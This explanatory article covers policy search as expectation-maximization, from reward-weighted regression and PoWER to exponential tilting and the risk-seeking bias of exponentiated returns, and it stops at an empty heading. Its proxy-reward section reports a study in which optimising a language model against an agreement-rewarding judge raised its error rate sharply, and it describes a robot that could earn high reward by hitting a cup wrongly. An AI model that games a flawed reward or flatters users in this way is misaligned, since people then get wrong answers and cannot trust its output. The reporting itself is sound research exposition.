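# Policy search as expectation-maximization: reward-weighted regression, REPS, MPO and sampling-based planners

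## Policies, weighted samples and expectation-maximization

Policy search is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and numerical reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. In policy search, the designer fixes the form of the policy and the algorithm looks for good parameters (Deisenroth, Neumann and Peters, 2013, *A Survey on Policy Search for Robotics*).

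Many policy-search algorithms, and several planners for robots and vehicles, run the same loop. They sample behaviour from the current policy, give each sample a weight that rises with its reward, and refit the policy to the samples so that those with higher weights count for more. Reward-weighted regression is the simplest of these algorithms. The loop is an instance of expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for fitting statistical models with unobserved variables. The EM derivation shows what the loop optimises and when it can be relied on to improve the policy.

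### The task and its vocabulary

Take a robot arm that has to bring its hand to a target on the far side of an obstacle. At time step t the state s_t holds the joint angles, the joint velocities and the position of the target, and the action a_t holds the motor torques. The policy π_θ(a_t|s_t) is a probability distribution over torques, with parameters θ that might be the weights of a neural network. One attempt of T steps produces a trajectory τ = (s_1, a_1, …, s_T, a_T). Its probability, in the notation of Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, is

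p_θ(τ) = p(s_1) ∏_t π_θ(a_t|s_t) p(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t).

The factors p(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t) are the dynamics, here the physics of the arm, and do not depend on θ. Each step gives a reward, such as minus the distance between hand and target, and the sum of the rewards over a trajectory is its return R(τ). Policy search looks for the θ with the highest expected return E[R(τ)] over trajectories drawn from p_θ.

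Because the loop repeats, the current policy and the reference policy need separate names. The current policy generates the samples in each iteration and changes after every update. The reference policy, usually the one training started from, stays fixed and is the baseline for measuring total movement.

We also need to distinguish the true reward from the proxy reward. The true reward reflects what the arm's designers want, which is for the hand to reach the target without breaking anything. The proxy reward is the number the algorithm receives from a formula, sensor or learned model. The two can differ. For example, a camera that misjudges depth near a shiny surface may report that the hand is at the target when it is ten centimetres away. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026), the true reward is something like a physician's review of a drafted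 clinical note, which is too expensive to collect at scale, and the proxy is a cheaper grade from a language model. From here on, R stands for the proxy return, since it is the only return the algorithms receive.

### Expectation-maximization

Suppose a laboratory has a list of readings x from two instruments but has lost the record of which instrument produced each one. The missing label z is a latent variable, which is a variable in the model that nobody observed. Fitting the model means choosing the parameters θ to maximise the log-likelihood log p_θ(x) = log Σ_z p_θ(x, z). The sum inside the logarithm makes this awkward because the two instruments' parameters can no longer be fitted separately.

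EM gets around the sum with a lower bound. For any distribution q(z) that is positive wherever p_θ(x, z) is,

log p_θ(x) = log Σ_z q(z) · [p_θ(x, z)/q(z)] ≥ Σ_z q(z) log [p_θ(x, z)/q(z)] = L(θ, q).

The inequality is Jensen's: the logarithm bends downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Writing p_θ(x, z) as p_θ(x) p_θ(z|x) gives the exact size of the gap:

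log p_θ(x) = L(θ, q) + KL(q‖p_θ(z|x)).

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions q and p, KL(q‖p) is the expectation under q of log(q/p), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is never negative, because Jensen's inequality implies that the expectation under q of log(p/q) is at most log 1 = 0. It is zero only when q and p are equal.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. The E-step holds θ at its current value θ_k and sets q to p_{θ_k}(z|x), the distribution of the latent variable given the data, which closes the gap. In the laboratory this assigns each reading a probability of having come from each instrument. The M-step holds q fixed and moves θ to a value θ_{k+1} that raises L, which here means refitting each instrument's parameters to the readings, with those probabilities as weights. The likelihood cannot fall, because

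log p_{θ_{k+1}}(x) ≥ L(θ_{k+1}, q) ≥ L(θ_k, q) = log p_{θ_k}(x).

The first inequality follows from the bound, the second follows from the M-step, and the equality holds because the E-step made the bound tight. The argument does not guarantee a global maximum, and EM can converge to a local one.

### Success as the observation

EM can be used for policy search by treating the trajectory as the latent variable and inventing a binary observation, O = 1, that means "success". The probability of success given a trajectory is proportional to f(R(τ)), where f is some positive increasing function. The only data point is O = 1, and its likelihood is, up to a constant, the expectation of f(R(τ)) under p_θ, so fitting the policy by maximum likelihood maximizes the probability of success.

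Both steps carry over directly:

- E-step: q(τ) ∝ p_θ(τ) f(R(τ)), with θ at its current value. Each trajectory keeps its old probability times a weight that depends on its return.
- M-step: choose the new θ to maximise the expectation of log p_θ(τ) under q.

The M-step does not require a model of the dynamics. log p_θ(τ) is a sum whose dynamics terms do not contain θ, so only the terms log π_θ(a_t|s_t) affect the maximisation. With N trajectories sampled from the current policy and weights w_i = f(R(τ_i)), the M-step is weighted maximum likelihood. It maximises Σ_i w_i Σ_t log π_θ(a_t|s_t), where the inner sum runs over the states and actions of trajectory i. For a Gaussian distribution over a fixed set of movement parameters, the solution is the weighted mean and weighted covariance of the samples.

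The literature uses two main choices of f. Xu (2025), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, takes f(R) = R, which requires nonnegative returns. The likelihood of success is then proportional to the expected return, so EM guarantees that expected return never falls. *Weighted Maximum Likelihood for Controller Tuning* (2022) uses the exponential of the return, just as Levine uses the exponential of the reward at each step. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, adds a temperature η > 0, which gives f(R) = exp(R/η). The exponential allows negative returns, such as minus a distance, but EM then guarantees only that log E[exp(R/η)] never falls. That quantity can rise without a rise in expected return.

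In a smaller version of the arm's task, the policy only chooses whether to go over the obstacle, for a return of 3, or under it, for a return of 1. It starts with probability 0.5 on each route, so the expected return is 2. With f(R) = R, the E-step gives the upper route a probability of 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. The M-step can match this exactly, which raises the expected return to 2.5. The next two rounds raise the probability of the upper route to 0.90 and 0.96, with expected returns of 2.80 and 2.93. Each round triples the odds of taking the upper route. Over the three rounds, the KL divergence from the starting policy grows from 0.13 to 0.37 to 0.54 nats, and it approaches log 2 ≈ 0.69 as the policy becomes certain.

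This weighting depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 10 to both returns does not change the task, but the first update then raises the probability of the upper route only from 0.5 to 13/24, about 0.54. Exponential weights avoid this problem because a constant added to every return cancels when the weights are normalised. They depend instead on the scale of the returns, which η sets.

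The guarantee holds for an exact E-step and an M-step that raises the bound. Working algorithms approximate these steps with a finite batch of samples and a few gradient steps. Xu's practical version departs further from the theorem. It standardises the rewards within a batch, squashes them into the interval from 0 to 1, and then subtracts their mean. Trajectories with below-mean rewards therefore get negative weights, which no probability distribution q could have. Xu states that the theorem describes the idealised procedure.

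### The two orders of the KL divergence

Maximising the expectation of log p_θ under q is the same as minimising KL(q‖p_θ), because KL(q‖p_θ) = E_q[log q] − E_q[log p_θ] and the first term does not depend on θ. The M-step therefore projects q onto the set of policies p_θ by choosing the one with the smallest KL(q‖p_θ). The order of the arguments matters, since minimising KL(p_θ‖q) instead can produce a very different policy.

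Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means −2 and 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and we fit a single Gaussian to it. Minimising KL(target‖fit) matches the target's mean and variance, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √4.25 ≈ 2.06. Minimising KL(fit‖target) gives a Gaussian that sits almost exactly on one peak, and both peaks give equally good fits by symmetry.

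| Single Gaussian | KL(target‖fit) | KL(fit‖target) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2.06 | 0.72 | 2.10 |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 0.5 | 15.3 | 0.69 |

KL(target‖fit) averages over the target, so it becomes very large when the fit has almost no probability somewhere that the target has a lot. The narrow Gaussian misses the whole left-hand peak, and its KL(target‖fit) is 15.3 nats. KL(fit‖target) averages over the fit, so a missed peak adds little (here log 2), while probability placed between the peaks adds a lot. The wide Gaussian has its maximum at 0, where the target's density is about 1,500 times lower than at the peaks.

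Becker, Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Expected Information Maximization*, illustrate this with a robot arm that can reach a target by passing above or below an obstacle. They fitted one Gaussian to demonstrations of both routes. Ordinary maximum likelihood, which minimises KL(data‖model), averaged the routes, and the arm hit the obstacle and missed the target. Minimising KL(model‖data) instead gave a Gaussian that covered only one route, and the arm reached the target.

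Weighted maximum likelihood uses the averaging order, so an algorithm can give all the weight to trajectories that succeeded and still refit a policy whose typical trajectory fails. Another iteration may not help. In the symmetric example, the weighted mean of the new samples is again 0, until chance imbalances in the batch move it to one side. A policy class that can represent both routes, such as a mixture of Gaussians, removes the problem. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes policies from the averaging order as "reward-chasing" and those from the opposite order as "cost-averse". This seems a fair summary, because the averaging order keeps every region of high return but includes some bad regions in between, while the opposite order drops good regions to avoid bad ones.

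### The exponential tilt

Exponential weights have a justification that does not need an invented success event. Fix a distribution p over trajectories and a temperature η > 0, and look for the distribution q that maximises

E_q[R] − η KL(q‖p).

This asks for a high return and charges η for every nat of movement away from p. The unique solution is the exponential tilt of p,

q_η(τ) = p(τ) exp(R(τ)/η)/Z, where Z = E_p[exp(R/η)].

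The proof takes three lines, and Dandapanthula and colleagues give it with β in place of 1/η. Put the return inside the logarithm:

E_q[R] − η KL(q‖p) = η E_q[log(p exp(R/η)/q)].

Since p exp(R/η) = Z q_η, the right-hand side equals η log Z − η KL(q‖q_η). Only the KL term depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when q = q_η, so the maximum value is η log Z.

If the probability of success is proportional to exp(R/η), the objective also equals η times EM's lower bound, up to a constant, so the E-step and the penalised maximisation are the same computation. In both steps, q is the first argument of the KL divergence. The E-step trades off return against KL(q‖current policy), and the M-step minimises KL(q‖new policy).

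In the two-route example, with reference probabilities of 0.5 and returns of 3 and 1, a temperature η of 2 gives the upper route a probability of 0.73, and the tilted distribution has a KL divergence of 0.11 nats from the reference. A temperature of 1 gives a probability of 0.88 and a divergence of 0.33 nats, and a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.98 and 0.60 nats. As η grows, the tilted distribution approaches p, and as η approaches zero, all the probability goes to the best trajectories that p can produce. In some algorithms the user sets η, while others compute it from a limit on the KL divergence of each update.

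Trajectories with equal returns keep the relative probabilities they had under p. Maximizing expected return alone does not require this. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when several trajectories share the highest reward, a policy that always produces one of them is as optimal as a policy that spreads its probability over all of them.

The penalty limits how far the policy moves in each iteration, but the total movement away from the reference policy p_0 can still grow. If each iteration tilts the current policy at temperature η and the refit is exact, then after n iterations the policy is proportional to p_0 exp(nR/η), which is the same as tilting p_0 once at temperature η/n.

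The proof concerns only R, the proxy. Dandapanthula and colleagues measured the effect of an exact tilt when the proxy is flawed. They had the language model Qwen3.8-27B answer trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer, and they used the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user, as the judge. They restricted the output to the correct answer and the user's answer, which let them compute the tilt in closed form. The untilted model was wrong on 3.1% of the questions. Tilting it against the judge at η = 1/4 raised the error to 37.7%. Sampling noise and imperfect fitting played no part, so the whole increase comes from maximising the wrong reward. The setting was deliberately simple and the judge was built to be biased, so the result doesn't show how large the effect typically is.

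### Effective sample size

An algorithm that has only N sampled trajectories approximates q by the weights on those samples, and when a few weights dominate, most of the batch is wasted. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i².

The ESS equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single sample has all the weight. The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If the averaged quantities are independent with variance σ² and the weights are fixed, the weighted average has variance σ²/ESS, the same as a plain average of ESS samples.

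Four trajectories with returns 0, 1, 2 and 4 have exponential weights of 1, 1.28, 1.65 and 2.72 at η = 4, and the effective sample size is 3.5. At η = 1 the weights are 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6, so the best trajectory holds 83% of the total weight and the effective sample size is 1.4. A Gaussian refitted with these weights nearly reproduces the best trajectory, and its variance depends more on which four trajectories happened to be drawn than on the task. Murphy describes planners that track the effective sample size while extending a set of trajectories, and resample the set when the effective sample size drops too low.

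The divergence KL(q‖p) limits the effective sample size. For a large batch from p, ESS/N approaches 1/E_q[q/p], and by Jensen's inequality E_q[q/p] is at least exp(KL(q‖p)). The effective sample size is therefore at most about N exp(−KL(q‖p)). If an update gives KL(q‖p) = 3 nats, there is at most about one effective sample for every 20 drawn.

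## Weighting actions by reward and refitting the policy

### The relative payoff procedure

In 1989 Geoffrey Hinton described a learning rule that runs this loop without mentioning EM. His relative payoff procedure applies to a set of units that each switch on or off at random. Unit i switches on with probability p_i, one reward r follows for the whole set, and the rule replaces p_i with

p_i′ = E[a_i r]/E[r],

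where a_i is 1 if the unit was on and 0 if it was off. The new probability is the share of the total reward that arrived while the unit was on. With a single unit, this is the update from the two-route example.

Suppose two independent units are each on with probability 0.5, and the reward is 4 when both are on and 1 otherwise. The mean reward is 1.75. Outcomes with the first unit on contribute 1.25 of this, and the same is true of the second. Weighting by reward and refitting therefore raises both probabilities to 1.25/1.75 ≈ 0.71, which raises the mean reward to 2.53.

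Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the procedure raises the mean reward under stated circumstances, even when it changes the parameters by a large amount. Their proof maps the procedure onto EM. Let p be the current distribution over on-off patterns a, and let q(a) = p(a) r(a)/E_p[r]. For any new distribution p′, Jensen's inequality gives

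log E_{p′}[r] − log E_p[r] = log Σ_a q(a) p′(a)/p(a) ≥ Σ_a q(a) log[p′(a)/p(a)].

The right-hand side is zero when p′ = p, so any p′ that makes it positive raises the mean reward. Because the units switch independently, the right-hand side splits into one term per unit, and each term is largest when p_i′ is the probability under q that unit i is on. That probability is E[a_i r]/E[r], which is Hinton's rule. At this maximum the right-hand side equals KL(p′‖p), so the log of the mean reward rises by at least KL(p′‖p). In the two-unit example, the KL divergence is 0.19 nats and the log of the mean reward rises by 0.37 nats.

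The procedure has no step size for the user to choose. Its change in p_i can be rewritten as

p_i′ − p_i = [p_i(1 − p_i)/E[r]] · ∂E[r]/∂p_i.

A gradient method uses the same derivative but replaces the bracketed term with a hand-picked step size. A step size that is too small makes learning slow, and one that is too large can overshoot and lower the mean reward.

Like EM in general, the procedure can stop short of the best result. Suppose the reward is 4 when the two units agree and 1 when they differ. At p = 0.5, half of the expected reward comes from samples in which a given unit is on, so the update changes neither probability. The mean reward stays at 2.5, although keeping both units always on would give 4. A small imbalance between on and off is enough to escape this point. For example, if both probabilities start at 0.6, the next update raises them to 0.66.

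The rewards also have to be positive. If a single unit starts at 0.5 and earns −1 when on and 3 when off, the formula gives a new "probability" of −0.5. In the proof, a negative reward makes q negative somewhere, and Jensen's inequality no longer applies. The weighted fit's objective may also have no maximum, because making a negatively weighted sample less likely improves it, and log-likelihood has no lower limit. A reward of zero is less serious, but one exact update removes all probability from an action that always earns zero, and no later update can restore it.

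### Reward-weighted regression

*Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) extended the idea to continuous states and actions. The task was to find motor commands that give a robot's hand a required acceleration. An arm with more joints than the hand has coordinates can produce the same acceleration in infinitely many ways, and the reward favours commands close to a preferred resting behaviour. The standard formula for the best command needs an accurate model of the arm, and small errors in the model can make the arm unstable, so Peters and Schaal wanted to learn the commands from data instead.

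Each command earns its reward immediately, so every trajectory has one step and the policy has no influence on which states come up. Given sampled pairs (s_i, a_i) and positive transformed rewards u_i, the algorithm works on the bound

log Σ_i π_θ(a_i|s_i) u_i ≥ Σ_i q_i [log π_θ(a_i|s_i) + log u_i − log q_i],

where the q_i are positive and sum to 1.

In the E-step, the best q_i for the current θ is proportional to π_θ(a_i|s_i) u_i. When the samples come from the current policy, however, likely actions already appear more often in the batch, and multiplying by their probability would count it twice. The working algorithm therefore uses

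q_i = u_i/Σ_j u_j.

The M-step maximises Σ_i q_i log π_θ(a_i|s_i). Peters and Schaal chose a Gaussian policy whose mean is linear in fixed features φ(s) of the state. For one action dimension,

log π_θ(a|s) = −(a − θ·φ(s))²/(2σ²) − log σ + constant,

so the best θ minimises Σ_i q_i (a_i − θ·φ(s_i))². This is weighted least squares. Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ′ = (ΦᵀWΦ)⁻¹ ΦᵀWY,

where the rows of Φ are the feature vectors, Y holds the actions and W is the diagonal matrix of the weights q_i. The new variance σ′² is the weighted average of the squared residuals.

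### One update by hand

Let the state s be the distance to a target, and let the best action be a = s. The reward is 1/(1 + (a − s)²), which is always positive. The policy is Gaussian with mean θs, and it starts at θ = 0 and σ = 1. Five samples might look like this:

| State s | Action a | Reward | Weight q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
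| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

With one feature, the regression formula reduces to θ′ = Σ r s a/Σ r s². The numerator is 1 − 0.2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.8 and the denominator is 1 + 0.2 + 2 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 4.5, so θ′ = 0.4. An unweighted regression on the same samples would give 0.18, purely because of sampling noise. Averaged over the five states, the reward of the policy's mean action rises from 0.38 to 0.61.

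The weighted squared residuals give σ′² = 0.41, so the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.64 after only five samples. The policy explores less from then on, whether or not it has found good actions. The divergence KL(new‖old), averaged over the five states, is 0.33 nats, and nothing in the algorithm limits it.

The weights also determine how much each state influences the fit. The three samples with s = ±1 make up 60% of the batch but have 71% of the weight, because the starting policy does better there than at s = 2. When all states share one set of parameters, the fit therefore gives the least weight to the states where the policy currently does worst. Advantage-weighted regression, a later variant, reduces this effect by comparing each action's return with the average return for its state.

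### Adapting the reward transformation

The rewards in the arm task are negative and have no lower bound, so no added constant can make them all positive. Peters and Schaal transform them with

u(r) = τ exp(−τr), for r > 0.

This function falls as r rises, so r is a quantity to minimize here, even though it denotes a reward elsewhere in their paper. The resulting weights are those of an exponential tilt with temperature η = 1/τ.

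The algorithm learns τ along with the policy. In a second M-step it maximises Σ_i q_i log u(r_i), which equals log τ − τ Σ_i q_i r_i. The factor τ in front of the exponential cancels when the weights are normalised, but it is needed here, because without the term log τ the best choice would always be τ = 0. Setting the derivative to zero gives

1/τ′ = Σ_i q_i r_i.

The new temperature is the weighted average cost of the batch. As the policy improves and costs fall, the temperature falls too and the weights become more selective.

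In the five-sample example, using the squared error (a − s)² as the cost gives costs of 0, 4, 1, 4 and 1. One update lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.50, and a second pass over the same batch lowers it to 0.21. Further passes would put all the weight on the sample with zero cost. If every cost were higher by 1, the temperature could never fall below 1. The adaptive rule therefore depends again on where the cost scale has its zero.

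On a problem with a one-dimensional state, a one-dimensional action and a linear policy, Peters and Schaal found that adapting τ made convergence about four times faster and helped to avoid local optima. But adapting τ also weakens the guarantee. Each round raises a bound on the total transformed reward, and because τ is part of the transformation, some of the rise can come from a change in τ with no change in behaviour. Peters and Schaal also claimed that a strictly monotonic transformation of this kind leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) refuted this with an example in which exponentiating the rewards makes a gamble look better than a safe action with a higher average reward.

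### Tests on simulated arms

Peters and Schaal tested the method on two simulated arms, one with three joints moving in a plane and one with seven. Each arm first made random point-to-point movements under a simple controller, which supplied data for an initial policy. The learning algorithm then controlled the arm, exploring through noise in the motor commands.

The three-joint arm trained for about 2 hours of real time and learned to trace a figure of eight accurately. Its motor commands were almost identical to those of the analytic solution. The seven-joint arm trained for about 6 hours and tracked almost as well, but its joint commands were further from the optimum. Peters and Schaal thought it probably needed more training and more careful tuning. These runs show that the method can come close to a known optimum without a hand-built model of the arm, but not how it compares with other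 learning algorithms. Work on a physical arm was still in progress.

### PoWER: exploring with whole movements

A throw or a swing takes many time steps, and the reward often comes only at the end. In *Policy Search for Motor Primitives in Robotics*, Kober and Peters extended reward-weighted regression to such tasks by weighting each action by the sum of the rewards that followed it. Earlier rewards don't count, since the action cannot have caused them.

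This version still adds new noise to the action at every step, which works badly on a robot arm. The variance of the updates grows with the number of steps. The arm's inertia smooths out rapid changes, so much of the noise has no effect on the movement but still strains the motors and joints. The noise can also accumulate and move the arm into unfamiliar and dangerous states.

Kober and Peters's alternative is PoWER, short for Policy learning by Weighting Exploration with the Returns. It adds the noise ε to the policy's parameters, so the action becomes a = (θ + ε)·φ(s, t). If ε stays fixed for a whole episode, the robot tries out one smooth variation of the movement. In the simplest case the update is

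θ′ = θ + Σ_i R_i ε_i/Σ_i R_i,

where R_i is the return of episode i. If three episodes shift a parameter by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4 and earn returns of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the parameter moves by 0.39/1.8 ≈ 0.22. The whole perturbation now plays the part of a single action with a single reward, which brings the problem back to the form that Dayan and Hinton studied.

To reduce the number of robot trials needed, PoWER also reuses earlier episodes with correction weights. In practice it keeps only the best episodes, about as many as there are parameters. Peters and Kober (2009) describe the approach as "reward-weighted imitation", in which the robot imitates its own trials, giving more weight to the successful ones.

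Kober and Peters compared PoWER with several gradient methods and with the episodic form of reward-weighted regression. On two simulated reaching tasks with ten parameters, averaged over 20 runs, PoWER learned fastest and found a slightly better solution than the others. Episodic reward-weighted regression did worst on both. PoWER also found the best policy for swinging a heavy pendulum upright with limited torque, both in simulation and on a real robot arm, though the real-arm comparison used only three runs per algorithm. Kober and Peters tuned every method by hand, so a badly chosen step size alone does not explain the gradient methods' worse results.

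The hardest task in the PoWER experiments was ball-in-a-cup, in which a real seven-joint arm has to swing up a ball on a 40-centimetre string and catch it in a cup. The policy had 217 parameters, 31 for each joint. A person first guided the arm through the movement, but when the robot repeated it, the ball missed the cup by several centimetres. With PoWER, the robot first caught the ball after 42 to 45 trials, caught it regularly after about 75 and caught it every time after 100.

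The demonstration mattered because the reward was zero unless the ball rose above the rim and came down past it. If every trial in a batch earns zero, the algorithm cannot weight any trial above another. The initial movement therefore had to lift the ball above the rim, which took all 31 parameters per joint.

The definition of the reward also mattered. The reward depended on the horizontal distance between the ball and the cup when the ball passed the rim on its way down. Kober and Peters warn that without the condition on direction, the robot could learn to hit the bottom of the cup with the ball and earn almost the maximum reward. They met a similar problem in a simulated task where the arm swings a ball into a cup in front of it. The algorithm successfully optimised a reward based on a single distance, but the resulting policy often hit the cup from the side. They replaced that reward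 with one based on the sum of the distances to the top, centre and bottom of the cup.

### When the loop finds the best policy

Dayan and Hinton's result left open whether the improvements eventually lead to the best policy. Štrupl and colleagues proved that they do under a set of strong conditions. Let Q_n(s, a) be the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the current policy π_n, and let V_n(s) be the average of Q_n(s, a) over the policy's own actions. If the M-step can choose any distribution over actions in each state, the exact update is

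π_{n+1}(a|s) = π_n(a|s) Q_n(s, a)/V_n(s).

This is the relative payoff procedure applied in every state, with expected return in place of immediate reward. Under the new action probabilities, the average of Q_n rises from V_n to V_n + Var(Q_n)/V_n, where the variance is over the old policy's actions. The policy therefore keeps improving as long as it takes actions of unequal value.

The rest of the proof uses the ratio between the probabilities of two actions, a and b, in state s. Each update multiplies π_n(a|s)/π_n(b|s) by Q_n(s, a)/Q_n(s, b). The values never fall and cannot exceed a fixed limit, so they converge. If the limiting value of a is lower than that of b, the ratio of their values eventually stays below some number smaller than 1, and the ratio of their probabilities shrinks to zero. The limiting policy therefore takes only actions with the highest value under that policy, which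 makes it optimal.

The theorem requires strictly positive rewards, closed and bounded sets of states and actions, and continuous rewards and dynamics. The initial policy must give every action a positive probability, because the update multiplies probabilities and a zero stays zero. The update must use exact values, and the policy class must include every distribution the update can produce. Under these conditions, if there are finitely many states and actions, the error shrinks at least geometrically. Adding a constant to the rewards can make them positive, as the theorem requires, but it can also slow convergence, as in the two-route example.

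Štrupl and colleagues illustrated the result on a small grid of four rooms, where the agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one. Starting from 100 random policies, the updates converged smoothly to the optimum. They computed the values from the known dynamics, so the experiment does not test the updates with values estimated from samples.

### Why a single Gaussian can fail

A restricted policy class can break the convergence even when everything else is exact. Let the policy choose one number a, with the reward

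r(a) = exp(−(a − 1)²/0.08) + exp(−(a + 1)²/0.08).

The reward is about 1 at a = −1 and a = +1, and less than 0.00001 at a = 0. The policy is a single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.96, and its expected reward is 0.24.

The E-step produces two narrow clumps near −1 and +1, with an expected reward of 0.71. The M-step then averages the clumps, as in the earlier fit to two Gaussians. The fitted mean is 0 and the fitted variance is again 0.96, so the refit undoes the E-step's whole improvement and the policy stops changing. Its most likely action, 0, has the lowest reward of any action between the two peaks. A narrow Gaussian centred on +1 is in the same policy class and would earn close to 1.

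This is consistent with Dayan and Hinton's result, because the expected reward never falls. If the Gaussian starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, repeated updates raise its expected reward from 0.18 to 0.24 before it gets stuck. A Gaussian that starts off-centre eventually escapes, but slowly. From a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.96, it takes roughly 80 exact updates to reach the peak at +1.

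An unrestricted policy keeps both clumps under the same reward and starting distribution, restricted to a bounded interval so that the theorem applies. Its expected reward rises from 0.24 to about 0.71 and then 0.82, and approaches 1. In both cases, the rewards are positive, the calculations are exact and the starting distribution covers every action. The cases differ in the policy class. The theorem assumes that the new policy can match the weighted distribution exactly, which a single Gaussian cannot do when there are two clumps.

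Peters and Schaal trained controllers for robot arms, where two motor commands from different postures can each produce the required hand acceleration while their average does not. Near any one posture and velocity, however, the hand's acceleration depends linearly on the command, so the average of several correct commands is also correct. They therefore divided the states into small regions and fitted a separate linear controller in each.

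Even with a flexible policy class, EM can miss the optimal policy when the batch is small. Vlassis and Toussaint (2009), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning as Mixture Learning*, tested a sample-based EM algorithm on a small chain of states, with a separate probability for every action in every state. The algorithm found the optimal policy in all five runs with 50 trajectories per iteration, but often converged to a worse one with 10.

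## Why exponentiated returns favour lucky trajectories

A return usually depends on chance as well as on the policy. A gust of wind can carry a good throw past the cup, and a bad throw can bounce in. The expected return averages over this luck. Weighting trajectories by their return keeps expected return as the objective, but weighting them by exp(R/η) changes it, because a lucky increase in return adds more weight than an equal unlucky decrease removes.

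### What each weighting maximises

Suppose the policy picks an action a and the return then depends on chance. In a large batch, the update multiplies the probability of a by its average weight, E[f(R)|a], and then normalises. With f(R) = R, this factor is the action's expected return, so good and bad luck cancel. With f(R) = exp(R/η), good luck raises the factor more than equally large bad luck lowers it. At η = 2, an action that returns 3 or 7 with equal probability gets weights of 4.5 and 33.1, which average 18.8. An action that always returns 5 has the same expected return but gets a weight of only 12.2.

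The quantity that EM raises in the exponential case is E[exp(R/η)]. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by η converts it back into units of return:

C_η = η log E[exp(R/η)].

This is the certainty equivalent, the fixed return that has the same value under the objective as the random one. *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (Nass, Belousov and Peters, 2019) studies the same quantity with γ = −1/η.

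Expanding the exponential for large η gives

E[exp(R/η)] = 1 + E[R]/η + E[R²]/(2η²) + …

Since log(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + …, the certainty equivalent is

C_η = E[R] + Var(R)/(2η) + terms of order 1/η².

The variance has a positive coefficient, so the objective is risk-seeking, and a large enough increase in variance can outweigh a lower expected return. For Gaussian returns, the first two terms give C_η exactly. In general, Jensen's inequality implies that C_η is at least E[R], with equality only when the return never varies. C_η approaches E[R] as η grows and the highest possible return as η falls to zero.

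### A safe return against a gamble

Let one option always return 5, and let the other return 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The gamble has an expected return of 4, so the safe option is better. At η = 2, however, the gamble's certainty equivalent is

2 log(0.4 e⁵ + 0.6) ≈ 8.2,

and the gamble wins. At η = 20 it is 20 log(0.4 e^0.5 + 0.6) ≈ 4.6, and the gamble loses. The two options tie at η ≈ 12.3. The gamble's variance is 24, so the expansion gives 4 + 24/40 = 4.6 at η = 20, which is accurate. At η = 2 it gives 10, which is well above the true value, because the omitted terms are no longer small.

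A policy that starts with probability 0.5 on each option has an expected return of 4.5. One exact update at temperature η = 2 raises the probability of the gamble to 0.83 and lowers the expected return to 4.17. After two more updates the probability is above 0.99. These updates still satisfy the EM guarantee because they raise the policy's certainty equivalent, which goes from 7.2 to 7.9 in the first update. Weighting by the return itself would instead lower the probability of the gamble to 0.44. A temperature of 20 also lowers the probability, but it takes about 36 updates to halve the odds of gambling.

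The value of 8.2 comes from the tilted distribution, which at η = 2 changes how often the gamble wins as well as how often the policy gambles. Among the weighted samples of the gamble, 99% are wins, which would give an expected return of 9.9. Raising the probability of winning from 40% to 99% gives a KL divergence of 0.86 nats, or a penalty of 1.7 after multiplying by η. Subtracting this penalty from 9.9 leaves 8.2. Levine describes this change in the odds as an assumption that the agent can partly control the dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true ones. But the M-step can only refit the policy. It can match how often the weighted samples gamble, but the real probability of winning remains 40%.

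Larger prizes make the problem worse. A gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.04 also has an expected return of 4, but its certainty equivalent at η = 2 is about 94. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026), an analysis of fine-tuning methods for language models, classifies exponential weighting as unboundedly risk-seeking and finds that rules which only rank the samples are risk-seeking within bounds. If the algorithm keeps the top tenth of samples and weights them equally, a kept sample that pays 100 counts no more than one that pays 10, and no action's probability can rise more than tenfold in one update. But the preference for luck remains. With the original gamble and equal starting probabilities, a fifth of all samples are winning gambles, so the top tenth contains nothing else.

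*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) tested the prediction on a three-state problem. The state on the right gave slightly more reward than the state on the left, but wind blew the agent out of it half the time, so going left had the higher expected return. The paper compared its method, which maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of expected return, with VMBPO (variational model-based policy optimization), which maximises the expected exponentiated return. The paper's method learned to go left, while VMBPO learned to go right and got lower, more variable returns.

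A practical version of their method also beat VMBPO on three larger simulated locomotion tasks. This result doesn't isolate the effect of exponentiation, because the practical version drops the lower bound from the policy's objective and the two methods differ in other ways.

Nass and colleagues varied the attitude to risk in a simulated badminton task, where noise disturbed the speed of the shuttlecock after each hit. Strongly risk-seeking objectives produced faster hits that overshot the target, and strongly risk-averse ones produced slower hits that fell short. The extreme objectives were also harder to optimise, so attitude to risk may not fully explain these errors. They did not manage to train hits with different levels of risk on a robot arm.

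### Noise in the reward

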